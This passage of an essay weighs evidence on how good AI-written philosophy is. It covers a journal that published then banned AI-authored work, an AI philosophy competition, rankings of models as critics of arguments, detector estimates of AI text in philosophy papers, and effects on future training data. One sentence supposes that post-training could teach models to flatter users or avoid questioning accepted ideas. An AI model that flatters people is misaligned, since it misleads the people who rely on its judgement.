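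Acceptance by a journal is a poor way to detect exceptional work. Referees and editors decide whether a paper is good enough, so they accept both a paper that only just passes and one far better than anything they could write. Evidence of the difference would have to come later, from whether other philosophers adopted the article's arguments or struggled to answer them. It is much too soon to judge that for an article from July 2026.

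Eleven days after Goldstein's account appeared, the journal prohibited AI-authored content altogether. This wasn't a verdict on the article's quality. Jason Brennan, the editor in chief, had described publication as an experiment, and Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes him as hoping that the arguments in the comments might inform the journal's policy, starting with whether authors should disclose such heavy use of AI more prominently. Goldstein had mentioned Claude in the acknowledgements. Brennan told Svensson that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow an AI to be listed as an author.

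Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* gives part of the journal's reasoning, which associate editor Seth Lazar had posted online. Journals spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent. That reason would apply just as well if AI wrote better papers than people do, because a journal that printed only the best work would then not help a hiring committee choose between two human candidates.

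Referees at other journals have also had to read AI-written papers, usually without anyone admitting that AI wrote them. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one philosopher reported often finding an interesting idea in such a submission and wishing that someone would write a good paper about it. The more familiar complaint is the opposite, that AI prose is fluent but empty. The same philosopher was losing patience, however, because about half of these papers seemed to argue that AI can't be a knower or give testimony. The repetition might come from the models, which tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests, or from the people who chose the topic. Either way, seeing many versions of an idea makes it harder for a referee to notice that the idea was good to begin with.

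### A competition for AI philosophers

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, philosophers at the National University of Singapore, have organised a more systematic assessment, the first AI Philosophy Competition. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. An AI had to do most of the writing, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to report how they produced each entry. The prizes for essays are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. Forethought is funding the competition, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

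The judges include David Chalmers, co-author of the survey of philosophers' opinions, and well-known specialists such as John Hawthorne, Hilary Greaves, Cian Dorr and Branden Fitelson. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls it a good panel but one that leans towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where language models might be expected to do better. This limits what the competition can show. If the winning essay proves a new result in decision theory, it will add to what is already known about AI's abilities from its work in mathematics, but it will be little evidence of whether a model can judge if someone is responsible for an action. However, technical judges are the most likely to notice when an impressive-looking formal argument fails.

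The reports on method should make it easier to separate the AI's contribution from the human's than it was with Goldstein's article. Entries might range from those where a human supplies the thesis and rewrites the weak paragraphs to those where an AI agent does everything. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an agent calling itself Clips that tried to enter an essay of about 2,300 words. It wrote to Weinberg about its difficulty in meeting the rule that every entry must have a human custodian, who gives a real name and email address but doesn't count as the philosophical author.

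The reports may also show whether the best methods fix weaknesses that AI companies will soon remove anyway, such as clumsy prose, or improve a model's philosophy in ways that would still matter in five years.

A competition rewards the best essay among many, so its winner is better evidence of how good AI-written philosophy can be than an average essay would be. If only 1% of AI-written essays were excellent and entrants submitted 200 (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one was excellent would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The judges would still have to find it, and human graders get tired and inconsistent. While marking 49 short exam answers in ethics, Braham noticed runs of leniency, runs of harshness and a bias towards neat handwriting in his or her own grading, and judged that Claude did the marking better.

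These judges could detect philosophy better than their own, since they know what good work in their fields looks like and each could say whether they wish they had written the winning essay. The ranking alone can't show this, because all the entries are mainly AI-written and first place shows only that an essay was better than the other entries. The organisers of a later competition could include a few unpublished essays by philosophers, edited to a common style, without telling the judges which they were. If several judges then ranked an AI essay above all of those, that would be much better evidence than any that exists now.

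### Comparing models as critics and judges

Philosophical competence also includes assessing other people's arguments, and there is some evidence that models improve at this with each generation. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranks models by how well they judge philosophical arguments. Newer models from the same company typically did better than older ones, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 ahead of Claude Opus 3, and a company's larger models did better than its smaller ones. Newer models could have done worse, since post-training might have taught them to flatter the user or made them less willing to question widely accepted ideas, which philosophers have to do.

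The ranking is weak evidence against premise 4 of the imitation argument, that skill gained on checkable problems doesn't carry over to philosophy. But newer models also differ from older ones in their pretraining, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

Agreement with ratings is also an awkward measure of superiority. Suppose that raters judge 80% of arguments correctly, that a model judges 90% correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. On yes-or-no verdicts they will agree on

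0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

or 74% of the arguments. A less able model that was right 80% of the time would agree with the raters on 68%, so the test does reward better judgement up to a point. But a model that simply reproduced the raters' verdicts, mistakes included, would agree on 100%. The highest score goes to the perfect imitator, as it would have in the Dennett experiment.

When language models replace human raters, they tend to favour work like their own. Takeshita and Matsuda's *AI哲学者* ("AI Philosopher") presents a system that analyses a philosophy paper, generates ideas and writes a commentary on it. Language models graded the commentaries, and the researchers concluded that they reached a certain standard of consistent argument and structure. The models' grades are weak evidence of quality until philosophers have read the commentaries too.

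The most direct comparison with human critics is informal. A philosopher who tests successive models by having them comment on dissertation work found that Anthropic's Fable far surpassed its predecessors. Its comments were better than those professors give outside their own expertise, though specialists writing about their own subject still did much better. This is one person's impression, but unlike most of the other tests, it compares the AI with both non-specialists and specialists, and could have found the AI better than either. It also fits Strohmaier's view that AI's main advantage in philosophy is its breadth.

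### AI-written text in philosophy's own literature

Some journals already publish AI-written work without announcing it, while philosophers still argue about whether they should. For *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) collected the full text of about 35,000 papers dated 2021 or later. They came from two well-regarded free journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* (196 papers) and *Ergo* (372), and two archives, PhilSci-Archive (4,723) and the PhilPapers archive (29,954). The 12% estimate is based on nearly 12,000 published papers from this collection.

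Noichl scored the papers with MELD, an openly available program that compares each piece of a text with typical examples of human and AI writing. Noichl used papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT, to set the threshold for AI involvement so that only 1% of this human writing would exceed it. By that standard, about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved AI.

If the detector still wrongly flags 1% of human writing, about one percentage point of the 12% flagged is a mistake. The detector will also miss some AI writing. If it catches 99.7%, as its developers report for their own test texts, the true figure is about 11%. If it catches only 80% of what the newest models write, the true figure is about 14%. The estimate also varies with the choice of detector and threshold, as Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) notes.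 Pangram, a commercial detector that Noichl thinks is probably somewhat better, reports wrongly flagging only one text in 10,000. Using it on the whole collection would have cost roughly $175,000, at about $5 a paper.

Noichl's 12% counts any text that seemed to have been generated or processed by a model, so it doesn't estimate how much philosophy AI has produced. It could include a paper whose author thought of every argument and had Claude translate it from Italian, as well as one whose author only typed in a title. A detector also doesn't measure how good a text is. At most, the figure suggests that text written with AI can get past referees fairly often.

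AI-generated text in philosophy papers matters more for future models, because their training data will include those papers. *The Pile*, an early training dataset, took its philosophy from PhilPapers, whose archive supplied most of Noichl's sample. Noichl found that AI-generated content is increasingly clogging philosophy's preprint servers, where papers are not refereed. AI writing is spreading at least as fast in other subjects. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg 2026) reports an estimate that 29% of the American doctoral dissertations filed in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2026 contain AI writing, up from none before 2023.

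Take the 60–40 split in favour of compatibilism again, and suppose that 12% of new philosophy came from models that always gave the majority view. The share of compatibilist text would then be

0.88 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.648

and a new model trained on it would learn a split of about 65–35. If AI wrote half the text, the split would be 80–20, although nobody had produced a new argument for compatibilism. Real papers should shift the balance less than this, because the human author often chooses the thesis, as Goldstein did.

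AI-written philosophy could also help later models become better at philosophy than humans. If models find objections that no philosopher had thought of, and referees accept the good ones, later models will learn from those objections as they now learn from Frankfurt's, and the text they imitate will no longer contain only human ideas. Whether this happens depends on the same referees and readers whose judgement is in question. Developers worried about the copied errors could use a detector like MELD to remove AI-written papers from their training data, but it would remove excellent papers as readily as bad ones.
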